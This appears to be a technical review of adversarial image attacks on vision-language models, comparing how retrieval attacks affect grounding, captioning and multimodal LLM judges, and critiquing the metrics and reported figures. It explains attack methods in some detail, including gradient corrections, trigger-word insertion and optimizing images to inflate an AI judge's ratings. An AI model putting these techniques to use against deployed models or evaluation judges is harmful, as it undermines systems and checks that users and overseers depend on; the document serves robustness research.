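DeBias-Attack thus lowers the model's score on the same captions by 29% or 58%, depending on which row a paper reports in its abstract.

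ROUGE-L drops least because even a caption for the wrong photograph scores well on it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two MSCOCO captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". Both contain the words "a standing on top of a" in the same order, which make up six of the ten words in the first and six of the nine in the second. With the first as the reference, the giraffe caption scores 0.63 on ROUGE-L and 0.42 on BLEU-4, both above the captioning model's averages without an attack. Its SPICE score is zero because the two captions have no statement in common.

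A drop in a score is easier to interpret alongside the score's floor, which is what captions for unrelated photographs would get. SPICE's floor is close to zero. In a captioning competition that Anderson and colleagues analyzed, random captions scored 0.008 and human captions scored 0.074. If ROUGE-L's floor on MSCOCO were 35, for example, DeBias-Attack would have removed 17.2 of the 25 points that a model could lose, or 69%. Measuring the real floor would only require shuffling the clean captions among the photographs and scoring them again.

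Chen, Fang and colleagues collected one extra human caption per test image and scored it against the other five. The human scores, multiplied by 100, were 21.7 on BLEU-4, 25.2 on METEOR, 48.4 on ROUGE-L and 85.4 on CIDEr. BLIP's captions under the RAO attack scored higher on all four metrics (30.8, 26.5, 53.9 and 104.6), although on different MSCOCO images. These scores hardly mean that BLIP's captions were better than the human ones, because a captioning model learns to produce the most typical description, while a person may mention something that the other five annotators left out. A high score after an attack therefore does not prove that a caption is correct.

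Shen and colleagues also average the five scores without rescaling them, which gives 57.33 for BLIP before the attack and 47.06 after it. CIDEr accounts for 55% of that drop because its values are larger. Its share would be 11% without the factor of 10 in CIDEr-D, which is there to make its values numerically similar to the other scores. The average therefore doesn't clearly show how much worse the captions became, although it ranks all nine attacks in the same order as an average of the relative drops.

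### Wrong captions and slightly worse ones

The scores are good at detecting a caption that belongs to another photograph. Anderson and colleagues tested them, using five reference captions, on pairs of captions for which people had chosen the one closer to the references. When one caption came from a different photograph, METEOR matched the human choice on 98.1% of pairs, CIDEr on 98.0% and SPICE on 96.3%. When the captions came from two models describing the same photograph, the rates fell to 66.8%, 64.6% and 68.2% respectively, compared with about 50% for guessing.

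An attack that turns the park into a kitchen with a stove should therefore show up clearly in the average scores. An attack that changes only the dog's color is more like the second kind of pair, so the scores may not reflect the change, or may even improve.

The scores agree with people much better when averaged over many captions. Anderson and colleagues correlated each score with people's ratings of correctness, which matters most after an attack, across 15 competition entries and a set of human captions. The correlations were 0.58 for BLEU-4, 0.65 for ROUGE-L, 0.81 for CIDEr, 0.86 for METEOR and 0.89 for SPICE. For overall quality, measured by how often people found a caption at least as good as a human one, the correlation was only 0.05 for BLEU-4, compared with 0.88 for SPICE.

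These figures make SPICE the best choice of the five for attack results, but it ignores grammar and assumes that captions are well formed. An ungrammatical string like those in Xu and colleagues' tests could keep part of its SPICE score if the parser still found the right objects in it. The competition entries also came from ordinary captioning models, so nobody knows whether the correlations hold for captions corrupted by an attack.

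Average scores also don't show how the damage is distributed. A 58% drop in CIDEr could mean that every caption lost 58% of its score, or that 58% of captions fell to zero and the rest stayed the same. An attack success rate would distinguish these cases, but it needs a rule for when a single caption is wrong.

### When a free-form caption counts as wrong

The choice of rule matters more for captions from multimodal large language models, because CIDEr-D works poorly on long answers. Its length penalty multiplies the score by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in words between the caption and the reference. For a 30-word description and a ten-word reference, the multiplier is 0.004, so the score would be almost zero even if the description repeated the reference word for word and added only true details.

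Exact match is too strict for most targeted attacks. Searching for a keyword is more lenient, but it can count failed attacks as successes. If the target is "bear", then "A man plays with a teddy bear" passes. In an untargeted attack, the absence of "dog" doesn't show that the attack worked if the model wrote "puppy" or described the man instead.

A third option is to use CLIP to compare the caption with the photograph. This needs no references and can recognize a true description in unfamiliar words. However, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that CLIP similarity reflects fine detail poorly. It also yields only a number, so someone has to choose a threshold to judge the caption.

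### A threshold that many clean captions would fail

Yu and colleagues used CLIP similarity to test DeBias-Attack on five multimodal models, including the older commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5. They used ALBEF to make the altered photographs, then asked each model to describe the picture within 50 words. They counted an attack as successful if the description's CLIP similarity was below the mean for the original inputs.

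If scores are distributed roughly symmetrically, about half of a model's descriptions would fall below the mean and count as successes even without an attack. The table shows the published success rates for DeBias-Attack and SA-AET, an earlier attack.

| Model | Success, SA-AET | Success, DeBias-Attack | Mean similarity, DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 3.70% | 10.50% | 0.2973 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.90% | 30.80% | 0.3017 |
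| Claude 3.5 | 52.71% | 67.71% | 0.2981 |
| GPT-4o | 58.70% | 67.46% | 0.3299 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.36% | 62.37% | 0.3264 |

The commercial models fit this expectation, with all six rates between 52% and 68%. SA-AET's rate on Claude 3.5 corresponds to 253 of 480 photographs, which is indistinguishable from the half expected with no attack. DeBias-Attack probably did affect Claude 3.5, but the attack accounts for only about 18 percentage points of its 68% rate.

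The rates for BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL don't fit the rule. Only 10.5% of BLIP-2's attacked descriptions scored below its clean mean, compared with the half one would expect with no attack. Taken literally, this means the attack improved BLIP-2's descriptions. BLIP-2 and Claude 3.5 also have almost the same mean similarity under attack, yet their success rates differ by 57 points. Either their thresholds must have been very different, or the rule used to calculate these rates differed slightly from the one in the paper. The clean means would help settle this, but Yu and colleagues don't report them.

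The paper also reports the success rate averaged over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, as evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on one threshold. But for a description with similarity s in this range, the share of thresholds above s is (0.40 − s) / 0.20. Averaged over all descriptions, this is just the mean similarity on another scale. For Claude 3.5, the formula gives (0.40 − 0.2981) / 0.20 = 50.95%, which matches the published figure exactly. The other four models match to within half a percentage point.

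In their third and more informative comparison, they checked which attack left the lower similarity for each photograph, leaving out ties. DeBias-Attack did so in 70.53% of cases on BLIP-2, 67.08% on Claude 3.5, 62.41% on GPT-4o and 56.66% on GPT-4o-mini. This is reasonable evidence that it is the stronger attack. It is still unknown how often either attack makes a commercial model produce a false statement. A better test would apply the same threshold to clean descriptions and report the difference, or ask people to check a sample for false statements.

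### Judges that can be attacked too

A multimodal model can also judge whether the caption matches the photograph, which avoids both the word counting and the arbitrary similarity threshold. But this judge uses an image encoder, just like the model under attack, so the same attack could affect it too.

Wang and colleagues attacked judges based on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters. The judges had to rate how well 750 images from the image generator DALL-E 3 matched a reference text. The attacker could change only the image, within a budget of 8/255, and wanted the highest possible rating. The attack works in three steps:

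1. A language model splits the reference text into yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations.
2. PGD changes the image over 100 steps so that the judge becomes more likely to answer "Yes" to all of them.
3. During the same steps, a second loss pulls the judge's internal state toward its average state for images that it rates highly.

According to Wang and colleagues, a long target text spreads the gradient over many words and makes exact control hard. Aiming at the single word "Yes" avoids this problem. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

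| How the judge scores the image | LLaVA-1.5, before and after | Qwen2.5-VL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" to one question (VQAScore) | 63.0, 98.6 | 75.4, 89.0 |
| Answers to many small questions (DSG) | 87.4, 98.1 | 82.4, 96.6 |
| A written rating (VIEScore) | 89.2, 89.9 | 82.0, 93.2 |

Random noise changed these scores by less than one point, so the increases come from the optimization. LLaVA's written ratings hardly rose, but they were already high for the unaltered images.

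These judges rated generated images, not attacked captions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a judge would misjudge a captioning attack. However, one of the simpler attacks in the same study has the same objective as targeted captioning attacks, which is to make the model more likely to write the reference text. It raised LLaVA's VQAScore from 63.0 to 79.8 and Qwen's from 75.4 to 86.7. If researchers show the altered park photograph to a judge built on the same model as the captioner, the judge may rate the caption about the man playing with a bear as correct, and the attack will look like a failure. With CLIP as the judge, the opposite error could occur, because the perturbation may lower the similarity score of a caption that is still true. Showing the judge only the original photograph avoids both problems.

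## What happens when retrieval attacks are tested on grounding and captioning

An attack on retrieval alters a photograph so that a model matches it less closely with its text. The attack uses no bounding boxes or generated sentences, so any harm to grounding or captioning is a side effect. Researchers measure this harm by giving the altered photographs to grounding and captioning models without optimizing them further. Lu and colleagues ran this test in 2023, and later papers have mostly used the same models and datasets.

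### The standard experiment

The test works as follows:

1. The attacker takes photographs with referring expressions from RefCOCO+ for grounding, and photographs with captions from MSCOCO for captioning.
2. Using the weights of the retrieval version of ALBEF, the attack changes each photograph until it no longer matches its text.
3. The grounding version of ALBEF receives the altered RefCOCO+ photographs and has to find the object that each expression describes.
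4. BLIP writes captions for the altered MSCOCO photographs.

The attack would alter the park photograph so that its vector in the retrieval model moves away from the vector for "the man in the red hat." The grounding model would then have to find the man in the altered image.

The grounding model differs from the surrogate only in its fine-tuning. The captioning model, BLIP, was trained separately, so the captioning test changes the model as well as the task.

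### Results at 2/255

The table covers attacks with a stated budget of 2/255. Its retrieval column gives the image-to-text success rate on Flickr30K for attacks made on ALBEF and tested on TCL. HQA-VLAttack and SADCA, like RAO, also pull the image toward texts that don't match it.

| Attack | Retrieval success | Grounding, validation | Test A | Test B | BLIP's CIDEr | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
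| None | – | 58.46% | 65.89% | 46.25% | 133.3 or 133.02 | both papers |
| Co-Attack | 15.21% | 54.26% | 61.80% | 43.81% | 125.5 | Lu and colleagues |
| SGA | 45.42% | 53.55% | 61.19% | 43.71% | 116.0 | Lu and colleagues |
| SimVLA | 63.65% | 45.87% | 50.19% | 36.82% | 114.04 | Shen and colleagues |
| HQA-VLAttack | 73.02% | 46.43% | 51.90% | 37.29% | 104.60 | Shen and colleagues |
| SADCA | 56.80% | 45.06% | 53.31% | 35.97% | 104.30 | Shen and colleagues |
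| RAO | 74.71% | 42.42% | 49.29% | 34.59% | 104.58 | Shen and colleagues |

Retrieval attacks also reduce grounding accuracy, but they do much less damage to grounding than to retrieval. SGA succeeded on 97.24% of image-to-text queries against the retrieval version of ALBEF, but it lowered the grounding version's accuracy on the validation split by only 4.91 points, or 8% of its correct answers. RAO succeeded on 99.69% of the retrieval queries, and the grounding version lost 27% of its correct answers.

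For comparison, Zheng and colleagues attacked ALBEF's matching score with full access to the grounding model. Their attack, also at 2/255 and with only the image changed, reduced accuracy to 36.54%. RAO caused nearly three quarters of that drop without using the grounding model's gradients, while SGA caused less than a quarter.

An attack's success at retrieval is a poor guide to its effect on captioning. SimVLA beats SGA by 18 points on retrieval but lowers BLIP's CIDEr by only two points more. SADCA does worse than SimVLA on retrieval but lowers CIDEr by almost ten points more. One likely reason is that the retrieval success rates include the effect of replacing a word in the text, which can't affect a captioning model. The best three attacks are within 0.3 CIDEr points of one another, so RAO's lead on retrieval and grounding disappears on captioning.

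### DeBias-Attack and a larger budget

Yu and colleagues used a default perturbation budget of 8/255, four times as large. Their DeBias-Attack lowered grounding accuracy to 44.31% on the validation split, 50.52% on test A and 36.14% on test B. It also lowered BLIP's CIDEr captioning score from 133.3 to 56.3.

The attack is based on the idea that a surrogate's gradient mixes changes that would disturb many models with changes that exploit only the surrogate's quirks. To isolate the quirks, Yu and colleagues optimized perturbations on images with almost no content, such as the average of all photographs in the dataset, and then added them to real photographs. With CLIP ViT as the surrogate, these perturbations transferred worse to ALBEF and TCL than perturbations optimized on the photographs themselves, but they held up better against the other version of CLIP.

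DeBias-Attack therefore optimizes a reference perturbation on the average image with a little random noise, alongside a main perturbation on the photograph. At each of eight steps, it adds both to the photograph separately and computes two gradients, g_m for the main perturbation and g_r for the reference. It then removes most of the overlap:

c = max(g_m · g_r, 0) / ‖g_r‖²

d = g_m − 0.9 · c · g_r

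The attacker finally uses a third perturbation, which moves in the direction sign(g + d), where g is its own gradient. Suppose an image had only two pixel values, with g_m = (0.03, 0.04) and g_r = (0.01, 0). Then c is 3 and d is (0.003, 0.04), so d keeps only a tenth of the first component of g_m. If g is −0.01 for the first pixel value, the attack lowers that value, because −0.01 + 0.003 is negative. Without the correction, the sum would be −0.01 + 0.03 = 0.02, and the attack would raise the value.

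The correction helps against models unlike the surrogate. With ALBEF as the surrogate, it raised the image-to-text success rate against CLIP ViT from 56.93% to 70.06%, but lowered the rate against TCL from 93.26% to 91.89%. TCL shares ALBEF's architecture, so exploiting some of ALBEF's quirks probably works on TCL too, and correcting for them weakens the attack. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' analysis, in which, to a first approximation, the correction improves the attack only if the target's gradient and the reference gradient point in opposing directions.

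The gain also depends on careful tuning. Replacing the factor 0.9 with 1.0 lowers the rate against CLIP ViT to 63.93%. Yu and colleagues found that 0.9 worked best by testing on the target models used in their main results, which an attacker without access to those models couldn't do.

The grounding model is another version of ALBEF, but the captioning model, BLIP, is not, so the correction should matter more for captioning. DeBias-Attack lowers grounding accuracy by 1.7 points more than SA-AET, an earlier attack without the correction, and lowers CIDEr by 9.6 more. These results fit this expectation, but the two attacks differ in other ways, and tests of the correction itself cover only retrieval.

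### The same attacks in four papers

Results for SA-AET seem to show how the perturbation budget affects each task. Shen and colleagues report a CIDEr score of 107.65 and a grounding accuracy of 47.44% at 2/255, while Yu and colleagues report 65.9 and 46.03% at 8/255. Taken at face value, these results show that quadrupling the budget more than doubles the damage to captions and leaves grounding accuracy almost unchanged.

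The paper that introduced SA-AET, *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024), contradicts that conclusion. SA-AET computes gradients at points between the clean photograph and its two latest altered versions, so that the search depends less on one path. It also compares images with texts only along directions spanned by a sample of captions. DRA, the attack it builds on, uses the same triangle of images but doesn't restrict the comparison to those directions.

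| Attack and measure | Lu and colleagues, 2/255 | Shen and colleagues, 2/255 | SA-AET paper, 8/255 | Yu and colleagues, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, retrieval success on TCL | 45.42% | 46.01% | 87.88% | 87.42% |
| DRA, retrieval success on TCL | – | 50.79% | 91.57% | 91.88% |
| SA-AET, retrieval success on TCL | – | 57.06% | 96.42% | 96.20% |
| SGA, BLIP's CIDEr | 116.0 | 115.45 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
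| DRA, BLIP's CIDEr | – | 111.30 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| SA-AET, BLIP's CIDEr | – | 107.65 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| SGA, grounding validation | 53.55% | 50.56% | 50.56% | 50.45% |
| DRA, grounding validation | – | 49.32% | 49.70% | 49.02% |
| SA-AET, grounding validation | – | 47.44% | 47.44% | 46.03% |

Yu and colleagues almost certainly used a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both tasks. That is their default, and they specify no other budget for these tests. Their SGA results also nearly match those the SA-AET paper reports at 8/255.

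Shen and colleagues' retrieval and captioning figures look like results at 2/255, but their grounding figures for SA-AET are identical to the 8/255 figures on all three splits, to two decimal places. Their SGA grounding figures are also identical on the validation split and test A. If their DRA figures were measured at 2/255, that attack would have done slightly more damage than it did at 8/255. But their Co-Attack figures are identical to Lu and colleagues' at 2/255. The grounding table therefore seems to combine results from different budgets, and the 47.44% and 46.03% for SA-AET were most likely both measured at 8/255.

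SGA is the only one of these attacks with a grounding result clearly measured at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Raising the budget to 8/255 increased its damage to grounding from 4.9 points to about 8, a factor of 1.6, and its damage to CIDEr from 17.3 to about 42, a factor of 2.4. Captioning may well be more sensitive to the budget than grounding, but one attack is weak evidence, and the grounding tests may also differ in whether they changed the text.

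RAO's own grounding result is harder to interpret too. At its stated budget of 2/255, RAO leaves the grounding model with lower accuracy than DeBias-Attack does at 8/255, yet DeBias-Attack lowers BLIP's CIDEr 2.7 times as much as RAO does. RAO may be unusually good at disrupting grounding, it may have benefited from altered expressions, or the grounding run may have used a larger budget than the paper states. Shen and colleagues have released their code, so a rerun could show which explanation is right.

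The published values for SGA vary most on test B, where the four papers report 43.71%, 36.61%, 40.66% and 41.34%, in the order of the table. Going by the 36.61% figure, SGA would be stronger on test B than SimVLA and HQA-VLAttack, both of which clearly beat it on retrieval.

Other tables contain similar oddities. In the SA-AET paper, the eight retrieval rates for Co-Attack built on TCL are the same for MSCOCO as for Flickr30K, although the two galleries differ greatly in size. Yu and colleagues' eight MSCOCO rates for this attack are all within 0.35 points of these, so agreement between the two papers' baselines is weaker confirmation than it seems. Yu and colleagues also give two success rates for DeBias-Attack from ALBEF to TCL, apparently with the same settings. The rate is 97.68% in their main comparison and 91.89% in the tests of the correction, and SA-AET's rate falls between them.

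### When the expression changes too

A grounding model receives a phrase as well as a photograph, and a retrieval attack usually alters both, so a test could use the altered photograph alone or the altered pair. Lu and colleagues describe giving the grounding model only altered images. Yu and colleagues attribute the damage to "the adversarial image-text pair". The SA-AET paper refers to multimodal examples, though its illustrations compare clean and altered photographs paired with the same words. Shen and colleagues use "adversarial examples learned from image-text retrieval", which could mean either.

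The difference matters because changing one word can lower accuracy more than perturbing the image does. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with full access to the grounding model, replacing one word lowered ALBEF's accuracy by 9.3 points, nearly twice as much as SGA's altered images did. Replacing the word may also change which object is the right answer.

Some of Shen and colleagues' results suggest that their test included altered expressions. SimVLA does far more damage than SGA to grounding but only slightly more to captioning, which takes no text as input. RAO's 42.42% is also lower than the 45.78% that Zheng and colleagues reached by pushing the grounding model's own image features away from their clean values. It would be surprising if a transfer attack did better than that by changing only the image, though RAO might, because its search is stronger. Reporting each attack with both the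 original and the altered expressions would make clear which were used.

### One perturbation for every photograph

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each photograph. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* tests universal perturbations, in which a single pattern has to work on every photograph. The perturbation budget is 12/255, six times that of the standard test. The paper's own method, Hierarchical Refinement Attack (HRA), takes about nine minutes to learn a pattern on one graphics processor, after which the attacker only has to add the pattern to each new image.

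To keep the pattern from fitting the surrogate too closely, HRA adds 0.9 times the previous gradient to the current one, along with 0.1 times an average of the gradients at the next few positions it expects to reach. (The paper's formula adds this last term, while its listing of the algorithm subtracts it.) For text, HRA looks for trigger words:

1. It masks each word in the training captions and measures how much the caption's vector changes.
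2. It puts the most influential words into other captions and measures the change again.
3. It keeps the words with the greatest effect across all the captions.

At test time, a trigger word replaces either a random word or the most important one.

The table compares HRA with five earlier universal attacks. Each attack learned its pattern on Flickr30K, so the tests change the dataset as well as the task. The captioning columns show only the effect of the altered image, even for attacks that also replace a word.

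| Attack | What changes in grounding | Grounding, from ALBEF | Grounding, from CLIP ViT | CIDEr, from ALBEF | CIDEr, from CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 51.24% | 51.24% | 131.38 | 131.38 |
| AdvCLIP | image | 48.21% | 50.45% | 121.79 | 127.14 |
| Gradient aggregation | image | 47.64% | 49.43% | 112.28 | 120.47 |
| FD-UAP | image | 46.08% | 49.09% | 113.26 | 119.63 |
| ETU | image | 45.49% | 48.50% | 109.34 | 114.81 |
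| C-PGC | image and a word | 39.22% | 41.59% | 112.69 | 117.33 |
| HRA | image and a random word | 32.60% | 34.21% | 108.19 | 106.60 |
| HRA | image and the most important word | 31.58% | 32.85% | 108.19 | 106.60 |

The paper calls the gradient-aggregation method SGA, an abbreviation also used for the older, unrelated Set-level Guidance Attack. The 47.64% figure is for the gradient-aggregation method.

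The strongest image-only attack lowers the grounding model's score by 5.8 points. HRA, which changes the image and replaces a word, lowers it by nearly 20. Much of the difference probably comes from the replaced word, but the paper gives no grounding result for HRA's image pattern alone. C-PGC, which also replaces a word, beats all the image-only attacks on grounding but loses to two of them on captioning. With ALBEF as the surrogate, HRA beats ETU by 14 points on grounding but by barely one CIDEr point on captioning.

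Changing the surrogate gives another hint. When the pattern comes from CLIP ViT instead of ALBEF, ETU's damage to grounding drops by about half, as expected for an image perturbation when the surrogate is less similar to the target model, but HRA's damage hardly changes. In the retrieval tests, replaced words also transferred well between models, almost regardless of the surrogate.

Retrieval tests that separate the image and text changes support this reading. With image patterns and trigger words from CLIP ViT, HRA succeeded against ALBEF on 70.28% of text-to-image queries, compared with 57.95% for the word alone and 21.23% for the image alone. Grounding resembles text-to-image retrieval because the altered text is the query. Expressions from the RefCOCO game are also short, so one trigger word can replace about a quarter of the description. HRA's developers acknowledge that people can notice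 the inserted words.

Captioning allows a cleaner comparison between universal and individual perturbations. HRA used a single pattern for all images at 12/255 and lowered BLIP's CIDEr by 23 to 25 points, depending on the surrogate model. SA-AET used a separate perturbation for each image and lowered CIDEr by 25 points at 2/255. An attacker who reuses one pattern therefore needs a perturbation limit roughly six times as large to do about the same damage.

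Clean grounding accuracy is 51.24% in the ETU paper and 58.46% in the other four, although all five test ALBEF on the RefCOCO+ validation split. This 7.2-point gap is larger than the drop caused by any of the image-only universal attacks, so comparing accuracies across papers can be misleading. Accuracy under attack is slightly lower for ETU (45.49%) than for SimVLA (45.87%), but ETU reduced the model's correct answers by 11% and SimVLA reduced them by 22%.

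### From grounding back to retrieval

The HRA paper also runs the test in reverse, learning universal perturbations with ALBEF on RefCOCO+, the grounding dataset, and applying them to retrieval on Flickr30K. The table compares their image-to-text success rates with those of perturbations learned for retrieval on Flickr30K. Each cell first gives the rate for perturbations learned for retrieval, then the rate for those learned on RefCOCO+.

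| Attack | What changes | On ALBEF | On TCL | On CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETU | image | 83.00%, 15.95% | 32.98%, 11.49% | 10.06%, 10.80% |
| FD-UAP | image | 67.47%, 30.39% | 27.82%, 10.12% | 8.83%, 6.13% |
| C-PGC | image and a word | 84.36%, 28.47% | 43.94%, 27.61% | 29.69%, 21.31% |
| HRA | image and the most important word | 91.76%, 46.51% | 65.12%, 41.31% | 40.98%, 28.83% |

Attacking ALBEF with its own weights loses most of its advantage when the perturbation is made with the grounding version of the model. ETU's success rate falls from 83.00% to 15.95%, even though the two versions share an architecture and pre-training. The change makes no real difference against CLIP ViT, because ETU hardly worked on it before.

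Transfer from retrieval to grounding isn't clearly weaker than transfer from grounding to retrieval. ETU's retrieval pattern reduced the grounding model's correct answers by 11%, and its grounding pattern made 16% of the retrieval model's correct answers wrong. The figures are 38% and 47% for HRA, and 23% and 28% for C-PGC. FD-UAP is the exception, with 10% and 30%. The first figure in each pair is slightly too low for a strict comparison because it is a net loss, and an attack can accidentally correct a few wrong boxes.

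These figures don't show how an attack designed to misplace boxes affects a retrieval model. Even when HRA trains on a grounding dataset, its loss uses no boxes and only compares the outputs of the image and text encoders, so the goal is still to break the match between image and text, as in retrieval. The test also stays on Flickr30K, which alone would favor perturbations trained for retrieval on Flickr30K over those trained on RefCOCO+. A stricter test would take a perturbation that moves ALBEF's box to the wrong object and check whether the same photograph still retrieves its captions.

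### What changes besides the task in captioning

In the captioning test, a small drop in CIDEr could mean that captioning withstands the attack, or that a perturbation built on ALBEF has little effect on BLIP's encoder. BLIP can also do retrieval, so researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring its retrieval accuracy on the same altered photographs. If BLIP still ranked the right captions first, the attack would have failed to transfer. If BLIP ranked them badly but still described the photographs correctly, captioning would have withstood the attack better than retrieval. The main retrieval comparisons in all five papers cover ALBEF, TCL and versions of CLIP, but not BLIP.

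Retrieval results for other models suggest that the choice of target model could matter a lot. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, SA-AET built on ALBEF succeeded on 96.42% of image-to-text queries against TCL and 55.58% against CLIP ViT, a difference of about 41 points on the same task. The success rate against BLIP could fall inside or outside that range.

Commercial multimodal models differ even more from the surrogate. The SA-AET paper tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen-VL, all now old models, on 100 Flickr30K photographs altered with ALBEF at 16/255. Each model described the photographs in up to 50 words. CLIP then ranked each description against 100 unrelated texts, and the attack succeeded if the description didn't come first. The descriptions of clean photographs always came first. SA-AET succeeded on 18 photographs with GPT-4, 24 with Claude 3 and 16 with Qwen-VL, while SGA succeeded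 on 6, 18 and 6.

Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 52.71%, for SA-AET on Claude 3.5, but about half of all clean descriptions would also meet their criterion. The ranking test avoids that problem but misses subtler errors. For example, a description that says the man in the red hat has a frisbee instead of a ball would probably still rank above 100 unrelated texts.

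## Why the same image encoder fails differently in different tasks

Attacks built on ALBEF's retrieval model damage retrieval much more than they damage BLIP's captions, but the captioning test changes the model and the score along with the task. Four explanations could account for the unequal damage. Each makes a prediction that an experiment can check by changing one thing at a time:

- Local features: retrieval compares one summary vector for the whole photograph, while grounding and captioning need details from particular places. An attack on the summary should then do little harm to captions, even on the same model.
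- Objective: the attacker optimized the image against one task and never tried to harm the other. A different loss should then change the damage to the other task, with everything else equal.
- Target model: the other task runs on different weights. The same altered photographs should then do very different damage to two models that perform the same task.
- Scoring: a success rate counts only answers that cross a threshold, and some scores have a floor well above zero. A different score for the same outputs should then change how large the damage looks.

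*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* mentions local features as a reason why retrieval attacks work poorly on captioning. A vision transformer represents local features with one vector per patch and summarizes the whole image in an extra vector, the class token. CLIP's cosine similarity uses the class token, whereas multimodal large language models usually read the patch vectors. *VEAttack* (2025) estimates that a perturbation aimed at the class token disturbs the patch vectors only (3 + ε_V)/√n times as much as one aimed at them directly, where n is the number of patches and ε_V is a correction term. For an encoder with 256 patches, that is about a fifth if the correction is small. ALBEF is a partial exception, because its fusion module also uses patch features when it re-ranks captions.

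### One pre-trained model, many tasks

Developers often fine-tune a public pre-trained model privately for their own task. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye et al., 2023) tests whether an attacker who has only the public model can break the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning changes all the weights but leaves the architecture nearly the same, so less changes between tasks in this experiment than in a test that moves from ALBEF to BLIP.

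Its image attack, the block-wise similarity attack (BSA), uses PGD to minimize

L(x′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos( uᵢⱼ(x), uᵢⱼ(x′) ) + Σₖ Σₗ cos( vₖₗ(x, t), vₖₗ(x′, t) )

Here uᵢⱼ is the j-th feature vector in block i of the image encoder, and vₖₗ is the l-th image vector in block k of the Transformer encoder, which combines the photograph x with the text t. Each term is 1 for an unchanged photograph and falls to 0.5 if the perturbation turns that vector by 60 degrees. The loss doesn't use an answer, box or caption, so the attacker can use it without knowing how the fine-tuned model will be scored.

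The full VLATTACK method also replaces a word when the image change fails, but the table only covers image changes. SSP and FDA are older attacks on image features. The captioning row gives the CIDEr score after the attack (it was 145.43 before), and the other rows give attack success rates on 5,000 examples that the model had answered correctly.

| Task | Budget | SSP on OFA | FDA on OFA | BSA on OFA | BSA on UniTAB |
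|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (CIDEr left) | 16/255 | 23.54 | 55.75 | 2.16 | – |
| Image classification | 16/255 | 19.44% | 12.31% | 41.35% | – |
| Question answering | 16/255 | 33.88% | 40.02% | 54.05% | 48.40% |
| Visual entailment | 16/255 | 15.11% | 20.90% | 29.19% | – |
| Grounding, RefCOCO | 4/255 | 16.00% | 27.06% | 40.82% | 89.70% |
| Grounding, RefCOCO+ | 4/255 | 22.28% | 33.26% | 46.44% | 90.96% |
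| Grounding, RefCOCOg | 4/255 | 24.80% | 33.22% | 54.63% | 91.31% |

The budget column comes from the paper's appendix. Yin and colleagues gave grounding a quarter of the usual budget because changing a single coordinate can ruin a bounding box and they wanted the differences between attacks to stay visible. The grounding rows therefore can't be compared directly with the others.

Under attack, OFA's captions became almost useless. A photograph of a horse got a caption about a person, and some captions contained broken characters. At the same attack budget, OFA still gave the right answer to about 71% of the entailment examples it had solved before. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because entailment has only three possible answers. A model guessing at random would be right a third of the time, so the attack's success rate would level off at about 67%, whereas the captioning score, CIDEr,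 can fall almost to zero.

Which task is easier to attack also depends on the model. On OFA, BSA succeeds about as often on question answering as on RefCOCOg, and more often than on the other two grounding datasets. On UniTAB, it succeeds on about 90% of grounding examples but only 48.40% of questions, even though grounding has the smaller budget. With equal budgets, grounding might be easier to attack on OFA too.

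UniTAB's failure rate is 37 to 49 points higher than OFA's on grounding, but nearly 6 points lower on question answering. The perturbation budget can't explain the grounding gap, because both tests used 4/255. Yin and colleagues say the two models have similar architectures and differ mainly in their training. UniTAB's pre-training concentrated on matching words with boxes, so fine-tuning for grounding may have changed it little, in which case a perturbation made on the public version would still work on the fine-tuned one. Measuring how much fine-tuning changed each model's weights would be a simple way to check this.

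The range is even wider when other models are included. On question answering at 16/255, BSA succeeded on 65.20% of examples with ViLT, an older encoder-only model, but on only 25.04% with BLIP. In both cases, the attacker used the pre-trained version of the target model. Some of the robustness that captioning showed against retrieval attacks may therefore come from BLIP rather than from the task.

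### Two attacks that change places

On OFA, SSP does more harm than FDA to captioning and image classification, while FDA does more harm to question answering, entailment and grounding. A single level of damage to the image encoder therefore can't determine every result, because the stronger attack would then do more harm on every task.

Scoring is an unlikely cause, since classification and question answering both use success rates at the same budget. Local features don't explain it well either, because SSP is the stronger attack on both classification, which needs one label for the whole photograph, and captioning, which needs details. Both tasks use a fixed instruction, while the other three come with a new question, sentence or expression each time. FDA may disturb features that OFA needs for combining a photograph with unfamiliar text, but two attacks on one model are weak evidence.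 On ViLT, SSP beats FDA even on question answering, at 50.36% against 29.27%.

### What the scores add

The measured damage depends on the caption score, even when an attack works this well. On the same captions, BSA cut OFA's CIDEr by 99% but its METEOR by only 74%, from 31.30 to 8.08.

Question answering has the opposite problem, because its attack success rate can count good answers as failures. Yin and colleagues treated only the most widely accepted human answer as correct, so an attack counted as successful even if it moved the model to another reasonable answer. They also had three people judge each of 650 answers from the attacked ViLT model and took the majority view. The judges found 287 answers definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct, which gives the attack a success rate of 44%, compared with an automatic rate of 78.05%. If the sample was representative, the automatic rate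 overstates the damage by more than 30 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues noticed that successful attacks on grounding stretched and deformed the original box. Such a box may still contain the right object, but it gets no partial credit.

### Which layers matter for which task

BSA's loss has one part for the image encoder and one for the Transformer encoder, so Yin and colleagues could test each part alone. They found that both parts matter, though how much each matters depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. On OFA, using both beat using either part alone for captioning and classification.

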